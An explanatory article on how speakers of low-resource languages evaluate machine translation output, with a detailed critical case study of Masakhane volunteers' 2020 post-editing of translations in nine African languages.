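# Volunteer and community evaluation of language model output in low-resource languages

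## Why speakers are asked to judge language model output, and how

In community evaluation, people from the community that speaks a language judge a language model's output in that language, in an exercise the community runs or helps to run. Developers typically use it when nobody on their team reads the language and no firm has a ready pool of paid raters who do. For example, a developer might train a model to translate English into Fon, which has about 2.2 million speakers, most of them in Benin, or into Dendi, which has about 257,000.

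Serious errors can go unnoticed when no one who speaks the language reads the output. WMT is a yearly conference at which research groups and companies enter translation systems for ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems meant to translate into Maasai often produced Swahili, a language from a different family, and that automatic quality scores would probably miss the mistake. A team that entered translations into Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese in a 2024 WMT task admitted that it could not check their grammar or meaning because no member spoke the languages, according to *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025).

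Developers also list many more languages than anyone tests. Among the models and benchmarks (standard test sets) that *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) catalogues, the model with the widest coverage lists 1,849 languages, while the widest benchmark covers 204. Listing a language means only that the training data included it, so someone who can read the language needs to judge whether the model writes it well.

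### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or data for building and testing language technology, however many people speak it. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) compares languages' speaker numbers with the sizes of their Wikipedias in May 2020. Afrikaans had 17.5 million speakers and about 91,000 articles. Igbo had 27 million speakers and fewer than 1,500 articles. Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had no articles, and neither did Fon or Dendi.

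The explanation is largely institutional. Nekoto and colleagues point to colonial governments that imprisoned authors for writing novels in their own languages, to missing keyboards, and to poor access to universities, which leaves fewer researchers from these societies to work on their languages. A small language with some institutional backing can have better digital support than a larger one. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) compares Cherokee, which has around 2,000 speakers, with Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000. Ethnologue, a catalogue of languages, rates digital support for Cherokee higher than for Kalaallisut.

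Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, complained that nobody had set a threshold for it, and found it applied to Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Massoud and Ahmadi counted 1,073 languages that papers had called low-resource or something similar, with between a few hundred and over a billion speakers. Their index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated text available for each. Nearly three-quarters score below 10, and more than half of those score zero.

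A shortage of data is only part of what makes evaluation difficult in low-resource languages. Nigatu and colleagues read 150 papers and found that definitions of "low-resource" drew on four things: social and political standing, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and software, and a community's say in what others build for it. By human resources they mean native speakers, linguists and language-technology researchers. A language with millions of speakers can still lack linguists and researchers, which leaves ordinary speakers as the only people who can judge a model's output.

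### Four ways of recording a judgment

One example can illustrate all four formats. The English source is "Take two tablets after meals". Translated back into English, one model's translation is "Take two tablets before meals" and another's is "Tablets two after meals take". The first has good fluency, because it reads naturally, but poor adequacy, because it changes the meaning. The second keeps the meaning but reads badly.

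In direct assessment, the evaluator scores each output on a scale, usually 0 to 100. She might give the "before meals" version 30 and the scrambled one 70. The method is quick to explain, and anyone who reads both languages can start immediately, but scores are hard to keep consistent. A nurse might reasonably give "before meals" a 5 because it could harm a patient. Organisers therefore have to calibrate evaluators against one another. Masakhane, a volunteer research community for African languages, avoided direct assessment when it judged its own models in 2020. Nekoto and colleagues gave the expense of calibration as one reason.

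Error marking requires more of the evaluator, who highlights the word "before" and calls it a major error. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), she also picks a category from a list, here mistranslation, and a formula turns the marked errors into a score. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), she marks errors without categorizing them, then scores the passage from 0 to 100 herself. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls the two schemes the de facto gold standards at WMT. Both require written guidelines on what to look for and how to score it, and an evaluator who can locate the error in a sentence as well as notice that something is wrong.

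That is tiring work even for people with the right background. For *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), researchers recruited 24 people through the crowd-work site Prolific to mark errors in Japanese–English translations, and two finished. People who do finish often mark different words. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between the passages human annotators marked was at most 0.51, where 1 means identical marking. In *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), ten bilingual speakers who tried ESA took about two minutes per translation. At that pace, a volunteer could judge about thirty translations in an hour.

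In post-editing, an evaluator corrects the output until it is acceptable. HTER measures the output's faults as the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected text, so lower is better. Changing "before" to "after" in the dangerous translation is one edit in a corrected text of five words, which gives an HTER of 0.2. The scrambled version needs two words moved, and if each move counts as one edit, its HTER is 0.4. The dangerous translation gets the better score because HTER measures the amount of repair, not how much an error matters. Post-editing also requires someone who can write the language as well as read it, which can be difficult where spelling is unsettled or the keyboard lacks the letters. However, the corrected sentences can later serve as training data or as translations that people can use.

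A pairwise vote takes the least skill, because the evaluator only picks the better of two versions and needs no training or rating scale. On an arena, a site where people compare two anonymous model answers, visitors usually type their own question and then vote. The site turns the votes into a ranking, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating players from their match results. But a hurried voter may well prefer the smooth sentence about taking tablets before meals, and the developer can't learn from a vote for the scrambled one whether it was fit to print on a medicine box.

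### Agreement, and scores from software

Whatever the format, one person's judgment could be a matter of taste, dialect or inattention. Organisers who can find two evaluators therefore give them some of the same items and measure agreement, that is, how far separate evaluators give the same judgment on the same item. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

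kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two evaluators sort translations into acceptable and unacceptable, and each accepts half of them. By chance, they would agree on 50%. If they agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for chance lowers the score more when nearly all the output is bad, as it often is in languages that a model has barely learned. If both evaluators reject 90% of the translations, chance agreement is 82%, and an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

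Kappa in this form suits categories. For example, Lankford (2024) used it in *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* to compare annotators who marked errors under MQM. For scores, researchers more often use a correlation. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items, from −1 for exactly reversed order to 1 for identical order. A severe evaluator and a generous one can have a perfect rank correlation without ever giving the same score.

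Agreement also depends on when organisers measure it. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset on the safety of language models in African languages, organisers told annotators in the languages with low agreement to review their labels, without saying which ones were in dispute, and agreement rose. A figure taken after such a review reflects what careful people settle on more than what one unprompted volunteer would have answered.

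Software can score output without an evaluator. BLEU counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference translation by a human translator. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters, so it gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. Both measure resemblance to the reference, so if the reference is bad, a good translation can score poorly and a bad one can score well.

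The WMT 2025 organisers used chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words and word pairs, to pick systems for human evaluation in Bhojpuri and Maasai. Nobody had established that newer metrics or model judges, which are language models set to score other models' output, were reliable for those languages. Human raters then scored the reference translations, which professional agencies had supplied. They gave the Bhojpuri reference 92.6 out of 100 and the Maasai reference 9.6, slightly less than the 9.8 they gave the best Maasai system. The Maasai reference may have been very poor, or the raters may have differed over what they were scoring. On the items that all four Maasai raters judged, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.17, against 0.85 for the Bhojpuri raters, although scores bunched near zero tend to lower a correlation anyway. Someone who cannot read Maasai cannot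 decide between these explanations.

### Where evaluators come from

Most evaluators of machine translation have come from research teams, crowd-work platforms or the translation profession. Zouhar and Kocmi list four kinds of evaluator: the practitioners themselves, colleagues who know the languages, translation companies and crowd workers. They found that 55 of 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics had no human evaluation, which they attribute partly to clumsy tools and partly to a lack of multilingual evaluators.

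A research team can judge only the languages its members know. At WMT in 2025, linguists, researchers and students connected with Charles University in Prague judged the translations into and out of Czech. Few laboratories could do that for an African language. According to a count cited by Nekoto and colleagues, five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five major language-technology conferences in 2018 were African. The field has grown since. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of two decades of research on African languages, lists the University of Pretoria first among institutions, but most of the other leading contributors are outside Africa. Affiliation is only a rough guide to which languages a team knows, since a laboratory in Pittsburgh may employ a speaker of Yoruba.

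Crowd-work platforms do not have workers in proportion to the number of people who speak each language. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech data in African languages, found no annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and trained native speakers instead. Even for Chinese, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found too few participants on Prolific to balance its samples. Recruitment is improving in some places. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a speech-recognition benchmark, recruited bilingual transcribers through African crowd-sourcing platforms at $10 to $50 an hour. For the 2025 WMT translation evaluation, the data-labelling company Toloka found four raters each for Maasai and Bhojpuri, while English–Japanese had 40. However, only two people judged the English–Ukrainian translations, so a small panel is not in itself evidence that raters are scarce.

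Professional translators are plentiful where governments, courts and businesses pay for translation. Icelandic has a translation profession, and the Árni Magnússon Institute in Reykjavík could supply WMT with paid translators who had between 3 and 25 years' experience. Few people make a living translating a language with little official use, but a cultural body can sometimes help. When WMT (2026) added Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of Italy, its partners for translating test sets and running human evaluation included a Ladin institute and the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage.

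### Volunteers, paid workers, trained evaluators and stakeholders

When the usual sources fail, organisers turn to people in the community, who go by several names. A volunteer evaluator judges output without pay. A paid community worker receives a wage or fee and is recruited through a local organisation or network. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform* notes that in ordinary crowd work, by contrast, workers rarely talk to the researchers and have no lasting part in the project. A trained evaluator is a linguist, translator, language researcher or anyone else who has learned to apply a rating scheme. A stakeholder is anyone the system affects, typically a speaker who would use it.

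These names describe whether people are paid, what skills they have and whether they bear the consequences, so one person can fit several. A Dendi-speaking nurse who once trained as a translator, and who checks health leaflets unpaid because her own patients will read them, is a volunteer, a trained evaluator and a stakeholder. Real projects have similar overlaps. *AfriGuard* had 30 annotators on paid contracts, all native speakers. The organisers recruited them through an African AI community and gave preference to people with a background in linguistics, annotation or translation. For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts about online violence against women, the main annotators were women who belonged to, or consulted for, civil-society organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria. The project's payments to those organisations covered the women's work, so they were paid community workers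 who also had an obvious stake in whether software recognises such abuse.

Roles also change over time. Nekoto and colleagues describe how someone might join Masakhane as a stakeholder who wants educational material in a local language and, with some mentoring, become a junior language technologist who builds the models.

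## A case report: eleven Masakhane volunteers in 2020

In 2020, eleven members of Masakhane spent ten days correcting machine translations from English into nine African languages: Dendi, Fon, Hausa, Igbo, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Swahili and Yoruba. They worked unpaid and without written guidelines, and often asked family or friends for help. Community members had trained the small translation models, each for one language pair, with free online computing. The models are now of historical interest only, but Nekoto and colleagues published enough figures that November to check what a handful of volunteers could and could not establish about them.

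### From 400 members to 11 evaluators

Masakhane began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school. *Masakhane* (2020), an earlier paper by the community, gives its aims as building a network of African language-technology researchers, making datasets and tools, and finding out how research distributed across a continent could work. The organisers recruited first at the Indaba, meetups and universities. They reached people further away through Twitter, conference workshops, press coverage and their own publications. *Lanfrica* (2020), which describes a catalogue of translation research on African languages, gives an early count of 144 participants in 17 African countries, the United States and Germany. Nekoto and colleagues later reported more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

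Nobody needed a degree or research experience to join. Few people in sub-Saharan Africa enrol in higher education, so a formal requirement would have kept out many of the speakers the project needed. The organisers assigned no fixed roles. Members talked on Slack and in weekly video calls, voted on the agendas, and shared meeting notes so that people could drop out for a while and come back. Newcomers could follow a tutorial on training a translation model.

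In February 2020, 37 members answered a voluntary survey. Most were undergraduates, not necessarily in computer science. Nekoto and colleagues report that 86.5% of respondents, which matches 32 of the 37, said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. They take this as a sign of a healthy community, although more active members were probably more likely to respond.

The eleven evaluators made up less than 3% of Masakhane's more than 400 members. Nekoto and colleagues do not report how many people they asked, and many members presumably spoke none of the nine languages, so this percentage is not a turnout rate. More participants, 32, contributed translation models, but they had about a year, whereas the evaluation lasted ten days.

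### The task and the yield

The volunteers corrected a survey about COVID-19 and a selection of sentences from TED talks, between 30 and 120 per language. The survey had 39 questions and statements, which included medical terms and vocabulary that was new at the time. The models were trained almost entirely on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications, though the Hausa model also had other sources. For many African languages, most translated text is religious, and the community wanted to know whether its models could handle anything else. Researchers could also send out the corrected survey to collect responses, and the corrected talks added languages that the TED collection had lacked.

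The volunteers often involved family or friends "to determine the most correct translations". Nekoto and colleagues do not report how many of these people helped, which sentences were discussed or how disagreements were settled.

The organisers said they set no sentence quota, time limit or guidelines because the work was voluntary and because nobody had yet written guidelines for evaluating translations into these languages or estimated how long it should take. That the work was voluntary is a good reason to avoid quotas, since a volunteer who can manage only 30 sentences might otherwise do none. The lack of existing guidelines is a weaker reason for giving none, because some useful instructions do not depend on the language. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, told their volunteer editors to make as few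 changes as possible while giving the sentence the right meaning and correct grammar. Members of the Masakhane community did write guidelines for later projects.

Nekoto and colleagues report 707 evaluated translations, or about 64 per volunteer. However, the sentence counts in their appendix, listed by language and text, add up to 747, or about 68 per volunteer. They do not explain the difference of 40. Two people corrected the Hausa survey, and counting it only once would remove 39 of the 40 extra sentences.

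The counts varied widely around the average. Luo had 30 corrected sentences and Hausa had 198. Only one of the two Hausa evaluators has a score for the TED talks, so that person seems to have corrected 159 sentences and the other 39.

Annotators in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) took three to seven minutes to correct a sentence. At that rate, 64 sentences would take roughly three to seven and a half hours, or 20 to 45 minutes a day for ten days. The Masakhane volunteers may well have needed longer, because they also had to look up terms and consult relatives. Even so, an organiser could reasonably ask this much of someone who is working or studying.

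### Why the volunteers corrected instead of scoring

Nekoto and colleagues chose post-editing because it avoids the work of calibrating scores and because corrections have more uses. Developers can sort the edits by type of error or train the model further on the corrected sentences. Writers and translators can use the corrections when they discuss how to standardise the language.

For the point about cost they cite *Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018), which describes direct assessment as the cheaper of the two methods when it comes to collecting data. The expense lies in making the scores comparable afterwards. In the data that Bentivogli and colleagues used, bilingual linguists gave at least two scores to each sentence. The organisers slipped in deliberately damaged translations to catch people who were scoring at random, and then adjusted for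 each person's severity:

standardised score = (score − that evaluator's average) / that evaluator's standard deviation

Standardising each evaluator's scores works when the same evaluators score several systems. With one evaluator per language, it would remove differences between the models as well as differences between the evaluators. If the Dendi evaluator gave an average of 10 out of 100 and the Swahili evaluator an average of 80, both languages would average zero after standardising. Masakhane would therefore have needed more evaluators, not just more money, to calibrate direct assessments properly.

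In post-editing, software counts the edits in the same way for everyone, but the evaluators still decide what to change, so the problem can remain.

### How HTER works

Snover and colleagues devised HTER, in which an editor corrects the output and a program then looks for the smallest number of edits that would turn the output into the corrected version. The program divides that number by the length of the corrected version. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a run of words.

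For example, if a model writes "the children goes at school" and the evaluator corrects it to "the children go to school", she has made two edits, replacing "goes" with "go" and "at" with "to". The corrected sentence has five words, so HTER is 2/5, or 0.40.

HTER can exceed 1 because the output can be longer than the correction. If the right translation is "wash your hands often" and the model produces six wrong words, correcting them means replacing four and deleting two. That is six edits divided by four words, or 1.5. A model that keeps repeating a word can score far higher. Nekoto and colleagues averaged the scores of individual sentences, so a few very high scores can dominate the result. For example, nine sentences at 0.5 and one at 8 average 1.25.

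HTER tracks people's opinions of translations fairly well. Snover and colleagues found that its scores for 200 Arabic–English translations had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of two judges' ratings, while the judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with each other. Graham and colleagues objected that the 2006 study had covered one language pair and two systems, one poor and one among the best, which could exaggerate the correlation. Snover and colleagues had also coached their editors to keep the edit count down. Graham and colleagues repeated the test without coaching, on nine language pairs with translations from 131 systems and at least 15 ratings per translation. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.78.

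These results come from English paired with Arabic and with large European languages, and from editors who were trying to change as little as possible. Snover and colleagues warned that HTER is much higher when editors have no reason to keep their changes small. Nekoto and colleagues do not mention telling the volunteers to keep their changes small. A volunteer who rewrote a clumsy but correct sentence in better Shona would have raised the model's HTER without finding an error.

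### What the corrections showed

The table gives the main results. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. It compares the output for religious text with existing translations in JW300, and the output for the survey and the talks with the volunteers' corrections.

| Language | Training sentence pairs | BLEU, religious text | BLEU, survey | BLEU, TED | HTER, survey | HTER, TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
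| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – | 1.11 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – | 0.92 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 | – | 1.26 |
| Hausa (first evaluator) | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hausa (second evaluator) | 333,845 | 41.1 | 26.6 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
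| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – | 0.53 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 | – | 0.32 |

Dendi is the clearest case. On religious text the model scored 22.3, close to the score for Nigerian Pidgin, and a developer who could not read Dendi might have thought it a reasonable start. On the survey, however, the evaluator replaced practically everything. A very strict evaluator might double the number of edits to a decent translation but would hardly replace nearly all of it, so this finding does not depend much on who the evaluator was. The way the community built the religious test set may explain part of the contrast. It chose the English sentences that occurred in the most languages, which Nekoto and colleagues acknowledge favours frequent ones, and a model can learn stock phrases without learning to translate.

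Luo has the worst HTER, 1.26, but its BLEU of 7.9 means that some of the output remained after correction. A few very long outputs among the 30 sentences could produce both scores.

Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the score on religious text overestimated the models' quality in every language except Yoruba. The figures for most languages support this, and the true drop is probably larger than they show, because a correction starts from the model's own words and so resembles the output more than an independent translation would. Bentivogli and colleagues measured this effect for Dutch–German and found that, on average, the systems' outputs were 30 edits per hundred words away from their own corrections and 66 away from an independent translation. Despite this advantage, the Igbo and Luo models' scores fell from about 34 to 11.9 and 7.9, respectively.

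Swahili and Shona are also exceptions. The Swahili score rose from 48.9 to 60.5, and the Shona score barely changed. The new text was scored against corrected versions of the model's own output, which is an easier comparison, so neither score is evidence that the model translated the new text better than religious text. The Swahili score means only that a Swahili speaker kept most of what the model wrote.

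The authors also suggest that the amount of training data predicted performance on new text better than the religious-text score did. For the seven languages with a corrected survey, the rank correlation with HTER is −0.93 for training data and −0.71 for religious-text BLEU (negative because a lower HTER is better). That agrees with their suggestion, but seven languages are too few to establish it.

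### Yoruba, Igbo and the problem of choosing a dialect

The Yoruba and Igbo models had almost the same amount of training data and fairly similar scores on religious text, and both languages use diacritics, the marks above or below letters. Yet on the COVID-19 survey the Yoruba model had an HTER of 0.09, about one edit in eleven words, and the Igbo model had 0.85.

Nekoto and colleagues attribute the gap to Igbo's many dialects. The model had learned from text that mixed them, so its output mixed them too. The evaluator had to pick one dialect and correct towards it, so every word from another dialect counted as an error, even if she understood it. With three such words, a ten-word translation that misled nobody would have an HTER of 0.3.

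Igbo evaluators lacked a suitable keyboard and had to find ways to type the diacritics. Medical and technical terms often had no settled translation. Even "data" was hard to translate, and the evaluators had to discuss whether to borrow the English word. Igbo-language news websites helped them settle questions of spelling and terminology, and volunteers shared solutions that often worked for other languages too.

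Decisions about diacritics can greatly change a score, because the software treats a word with a missing mark as a different word. Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* that the Yoruba words for language, crayfish, trap and balcony all become "ede" without their marks. When they used software to add diacritics to Google's Yoruba translations, the BLEU score rose from 3.7 to 10.6. An evaluator who restored every mark would also record a much higher HTER than one who left them out because the meaning was clear from context.

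But the dialect explanation does not fit all the results. On the TED talks, HTER was 0.55 for Igbo and 0.51 for Yoruba, so the gap nearly disappeared even though the Igbo model must have mixed dialects there too. Perhaps the survey's vocabulary varied more between dialects, or different people corrected the two texts. Nekoto and colleagues do not report who corrected which text.

The Yoruba survey result is hard to believe. The survey's vocabulary was newer and more technical than that of the talks, but the evaluator changed far less of its translation. Adelani and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the 2020 paper, called the Yoruba scores "surprisingly high" and noted that they were based on 39 and 80 sentences. They therefore built a test set of 6,633 sentences from news, talks, a book and other sources, which professional translators and native-speaker volunteers checked. On this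 set, a model trained only on JW300 scored 7.5 BLEU when translating into Yoruba. This does not refute the earlier 85.9, because they had trained a new model and compared its output with independent translations, which lowers the score. Still, the gap is so wide that a lenient evaluator or unusually easy sentences are at least as plausible an explanation for the earlier score as a good model.

A translation with a low HTER can also contain a serious mistake. Bentivogli and colleagues give the example of a Romanian sentence about a machine with no flaps, hinges or ailerons, which a system translated into Italian as having no flowers, balconies or lists. Fixing it took only about 14 edits per hundred words, but readers scored the translation 28 out of 100. Another translation, which used masculine forms throughout for a group of female friends, needed 48 edits per hundred words but scored 88.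 An HTER of 0.09 therefore does not show whether the few errors in the Yoruba survey were harmless.

### One evaluator per language

For every language except Hausa, Nekoto and colleagues report only one set of scores per text. Each score combines the faults of the model with the habits of whoever corrected it:

observed HTER = necessary corrections + optional corrections − missed errors, all per word of corrected text

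Readers cannot tell from one evaluator's total how much each part contributed. If the Fon evaluator rewrote sentences for style and the Shona evaluator corrected only outright mistakes, the Fon model would look worse even if the two models were equally good.

Bentivogli and colleagues used data from a study that accounted for differences in translators' strictness. The study covered nine translation systems in each language pair. Nine professional translators each corrected one output for every one of the 603 test sentences, with outputs assigned at random and in equal numbers from each system. A strict translator therefore raised every system's HTER by about the same amount. Masakhane had only one model to evaluate in each language, so it could not divide an evaluator's work among systems. A fair comparison between languages would need evaluators who could correct translations in several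 of them. The volunteers evaluated translations in their "language(s)", which suggests that some may have worked in more than one, but the published scores do not identify them.

Editors differ in how much they change. The four coached annotators in Snover and colleagues' study had average HTERs between 0.30 and 0.36. Professional translators also make optional changes. Bentivogli and colleagues found that, for about a third of the sentences, a system's output was closer to a correction of another system's output than to its own correction. When they scored each Dutch–German output against the closest of nine corrections, the average HTER fell from 0.30 to 0.24, so a single professional had made about a quarter more edits than necessary. The two Hausa evaluators' averages on the same 39 survey items, 0.71 and 0.64, differ by a similar amount.

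Differences of this size make it pointless to rank Fon (0.92) above Nigerian Pidgin (0.98). They are far too small to explain the gap between Yoruba and Igbo, unless untrained volunteers vary much more than these editors did. That is possible, since the annotators in 2006 had coaching and the translators in 2018 shared professional habits, while the Masakhane volunteers had to decide for themselves what counted as an error.

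Hausa is the only language for which agreement between evaluators can be measured. For each sentence, Nekoto and colleagues computed the BLEU score between the model's output and each evaluator's correction. They found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.56 between the two evaluators' scores, which they call modest. The evaluators broadly agreed on which translations were bad but differed over many individual sentences. With 39 sentences, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.3 to 0.75.

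The Hausa figure is also not a reliable estimate of agreement in the other eight languages. In *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages* (El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat, 2026), three native speakers per language chose between pairs of translations. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.83 for Hausa, 0.57 for Yoruba and 0.37 for Swahili. The task was different, but if Hausa speakers also found it easier to agree in 2020, agreement in the other languages would have been below 0.56.

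The same study gives some reason to doubt that corrections always improve a translation. El Oirghi and colleagues showed speakers recruited through Masakhane machine translations beside versions that Wikipedia editors had revised, without telling them which was which. The speakers preferred the unedited translation in 86% of the Zulu cases and 62% of the Igbo ones, but in only 27% of the Yoruba cases and about 4% of the Hausa ones. They often complained that the editors had left information out. Wikipedia editors have aims besides fidelity, such as shortening or adapting an article, so they probably depart from the original more than Masakhane's evaluators did. A second reader can also catch a bad correction. Snover and colleagues had other annotators check every corrected sentence, and these checkers changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small grammatical errors. Masakhane's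 volunteers had only whatever checking their friends and relatives provided.

Another source of doubt is that some evaluators may have corrected the output of a model they had trained themselves. Nekoto and colleagues neither report this nor rule it out, but they write that both stakeholders and language technologists served as evaluators, and 32 people in the community had contributed models.

### When a family decides together

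Asking relatives was sensible because an aunt who works in a clinic may know the usual word for a symptom, and a grandfather may recognise an expression that a student in the city has never heard. A second reader also catches oversights. If the aim is a survey that people can understand, an hour spent discussing it with family will probably improve it.

However, it does not increase the number of judgments. To measure agreement, an organiser needs evaluators who decide separately. In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff requires people who classify the same material to work independently and not discuss the task with each other. Otherwise their agreement might come from the conversation and would not predict what another person would decide alone.

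A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If *k* people judge a translation and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as precise as that of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Four strangers whose errors are unrelated count as four. Four relatives with a correlation of 0.8 count as 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2. People who grew up in one household usually speak the same dialect and learned many of the same words, and once they discuss a sentence the more confident ones tend to persuade the others. The correlation could easily be that high. And since the volunteer submits only the agreed version, nobody can estimate it afterwards.

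Consulting relatives therefore does little about the dialect problem. If everyone in an Igbo evaluator's family speaks her dialect, they will all correct the model's output towards that dialect and may feel more certain because they agree. A reader from another part of Igboland would be more useful, even one who knew the language less well. An easy remedy is for each person to write down a correction alone before the group discusses them. The organiser then has both the separate judgments and the agreed translation.

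Friends may also judge the work more kindly because they know someone who cares about it. Researchers have since run experiments on such personal ties.

The two Hausa evaluators may not have been fully independent either. Volunteers shared their solutions to language problems. If these two discussed terms before correcting the survey, their corrections would have been more similar, and 0.56 is higher than it would have been if they had worked alone.

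### What the authors claimed

Most of these objections apply to reading the table as a ranking of models, and Nekoto and colleagues did not present it as one. They described the whole project as an experiment on whether participation could advance translation research for low-resource languages. They proposed to judge it by the number and variety of people, languages, models, evaluations and publications, and by the health of the community. They called the human evaluation a "demonstration of the value of a participatory approach, rather than the empirical focus".

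The experiment succeeded as a demonstration, since volunteers produced usable corrections in nine languages in ten days, at a time when the authors considered ordinary crowd work infeasible for African languages. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether paying a few translators would have produced more or better corrections for the same effort.

The authors also claimed that this was the first human evaluation of machine translation for many of the languages. They knew of no earlier research specifically on human evaluation for low-resource languages. This makes the lack of a second evaluator easier to excuse, because corrections from one Dendi speaker were much better than having none.

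The Masakhane researchers also answer the objection that human evaluation is a waste of effort while the models are still bad. In their experience, evaluating early taught developers about the difficulties of each language and put them in touch with translators and writers. They offer no measurements of this, and their survey of members dates from February 2020, probably too early to capture any effect of correcting a COVID-19 questionnaire. The Igbo case is still some evidence for their claim. The evaluators found that the model mixed dialects, which developers could not have learned from a BLEU score and could try to fix by sorting the training text.

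In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, gave the paper and the Masakhane community one of its two Research Awards of the Year. In the citation, which appears in its *Awards Archive*, the foundation praised the participatory method and its contribution to "Knowledge Equity", the foundation's goal of including communities that others have left out. The foundation also said it expected the work to help a planned version of Wikipedia that would rely heavily on machine translation. It did not mention the evaluation results.

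Publicity for the award exaggerated the claim about being first. Fourie-Basson (2021) described the eleven volunteers and their 707 translations in *Volunteers develop first machine translation benchmarks for 30 African languages*, an article from Stellenbosch University, where two of the authors worked. Fourie-Basson wrote that this was the first time anyone had carried out a human evaluation of a machine translation system, but researchers had been doing so for decades in larger languages.

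## Later community projects that wrote guidelines

Unlike Masakhane in 2020, other community projects wrote instructions, which ranged from a few lines to a full rubric with practice items.

### Minimal guidance in Mali

In *Assessing Human Translations from French to Bambara for Machine Learning*, Leventhal, Tapo and colleagues (2020) tested whether Malian university students could supply translations for training a model. About 80% of Malians speak Bambara, but few write it outside school. The pilot rated human translations, but its translators faced many of the same choices as an evaluator who corrects a model's output.

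Seven students translated 10 sentences from Wikipedia and 22 from television news. Four wrote their translations and three spoke them. The students had minimal written guidelines in French and some spoken advice. The researchers wanted to imitate a large, unsupervised crowd, so they told the students to make a single pass, consult no reference works and guess when unsure.

Some students kept names in French, some spelled them as they sounded in Bambara, and a few used the standard Bambara spelling. They wrote numbers as words, digits or both. A reader would understand any of these versions, but BLEU and HTER would count the differences as errors. Leventhal and colleagues concluded that translators needed more detailed guidelines. A page of conventions for names, numbers and contractions would have settled most of these cases without anyone having to define a good translation.

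Standardising the judgments was harder. One Bambara speaker scored each translation as a percentage on exact meaning, closeness to the French wording and use of standard Bambara. Mali's official language academy confirmed that no standard test of Bambara competence existed, so the researchers checked the evaluator's skill by having him translate three sentences from a published medical text. His translations had an average BLEU score of 40 against the published ones. Three sentences are a small sample, and a competent translator can easily choose different words from the published version.

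The evaluator gave the written Wikipedia translations an average of 87% for exact meaning and the spoken ones 53%. For the news, which was written to be read aloud, the written translations averaged 83% and the spoken ones 77%. Because there was one evaluator and only three or four student translators in each group, the Wikipedia gap could come from the spoken method, the individual students or the evaluator's idea of exactness.

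### A label for every score

Turkic Interlingua, a community of researchers, engineers and speakers of Turkic languages, ran two evaluations in 2021. In the first, bilingual speakers rated samples of 250 sentences for adequacy and fluency from 1 to 5 (Mirzakhalov, Babu and colleagues, 2021, *A Large-Scale Study of Machine Translation in the Turkic Languages*). The researchers described only the two ends of each scale, so the speakers had to decide for themselves what a 2, 3 or 4 meant. The paper's main text gives no measure of agreement between raters.

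The second evaluation had a more explicit scale. In *Evaluating Multiway Multilingual NMT in the Turkic Languages*, Mirzakhalov, Babu and colleagues (2021) followed guidelines from TAUS, a translation-industry organisation, but had the resources for only two annotators per language pair instead of four. Both annotators rated 200 translations from 1 to 4, and every score had a label. For adequacy, 4 meant that the translation expressed everything in the source, 3 most of it, 2 little and 1 none.

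The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 4:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

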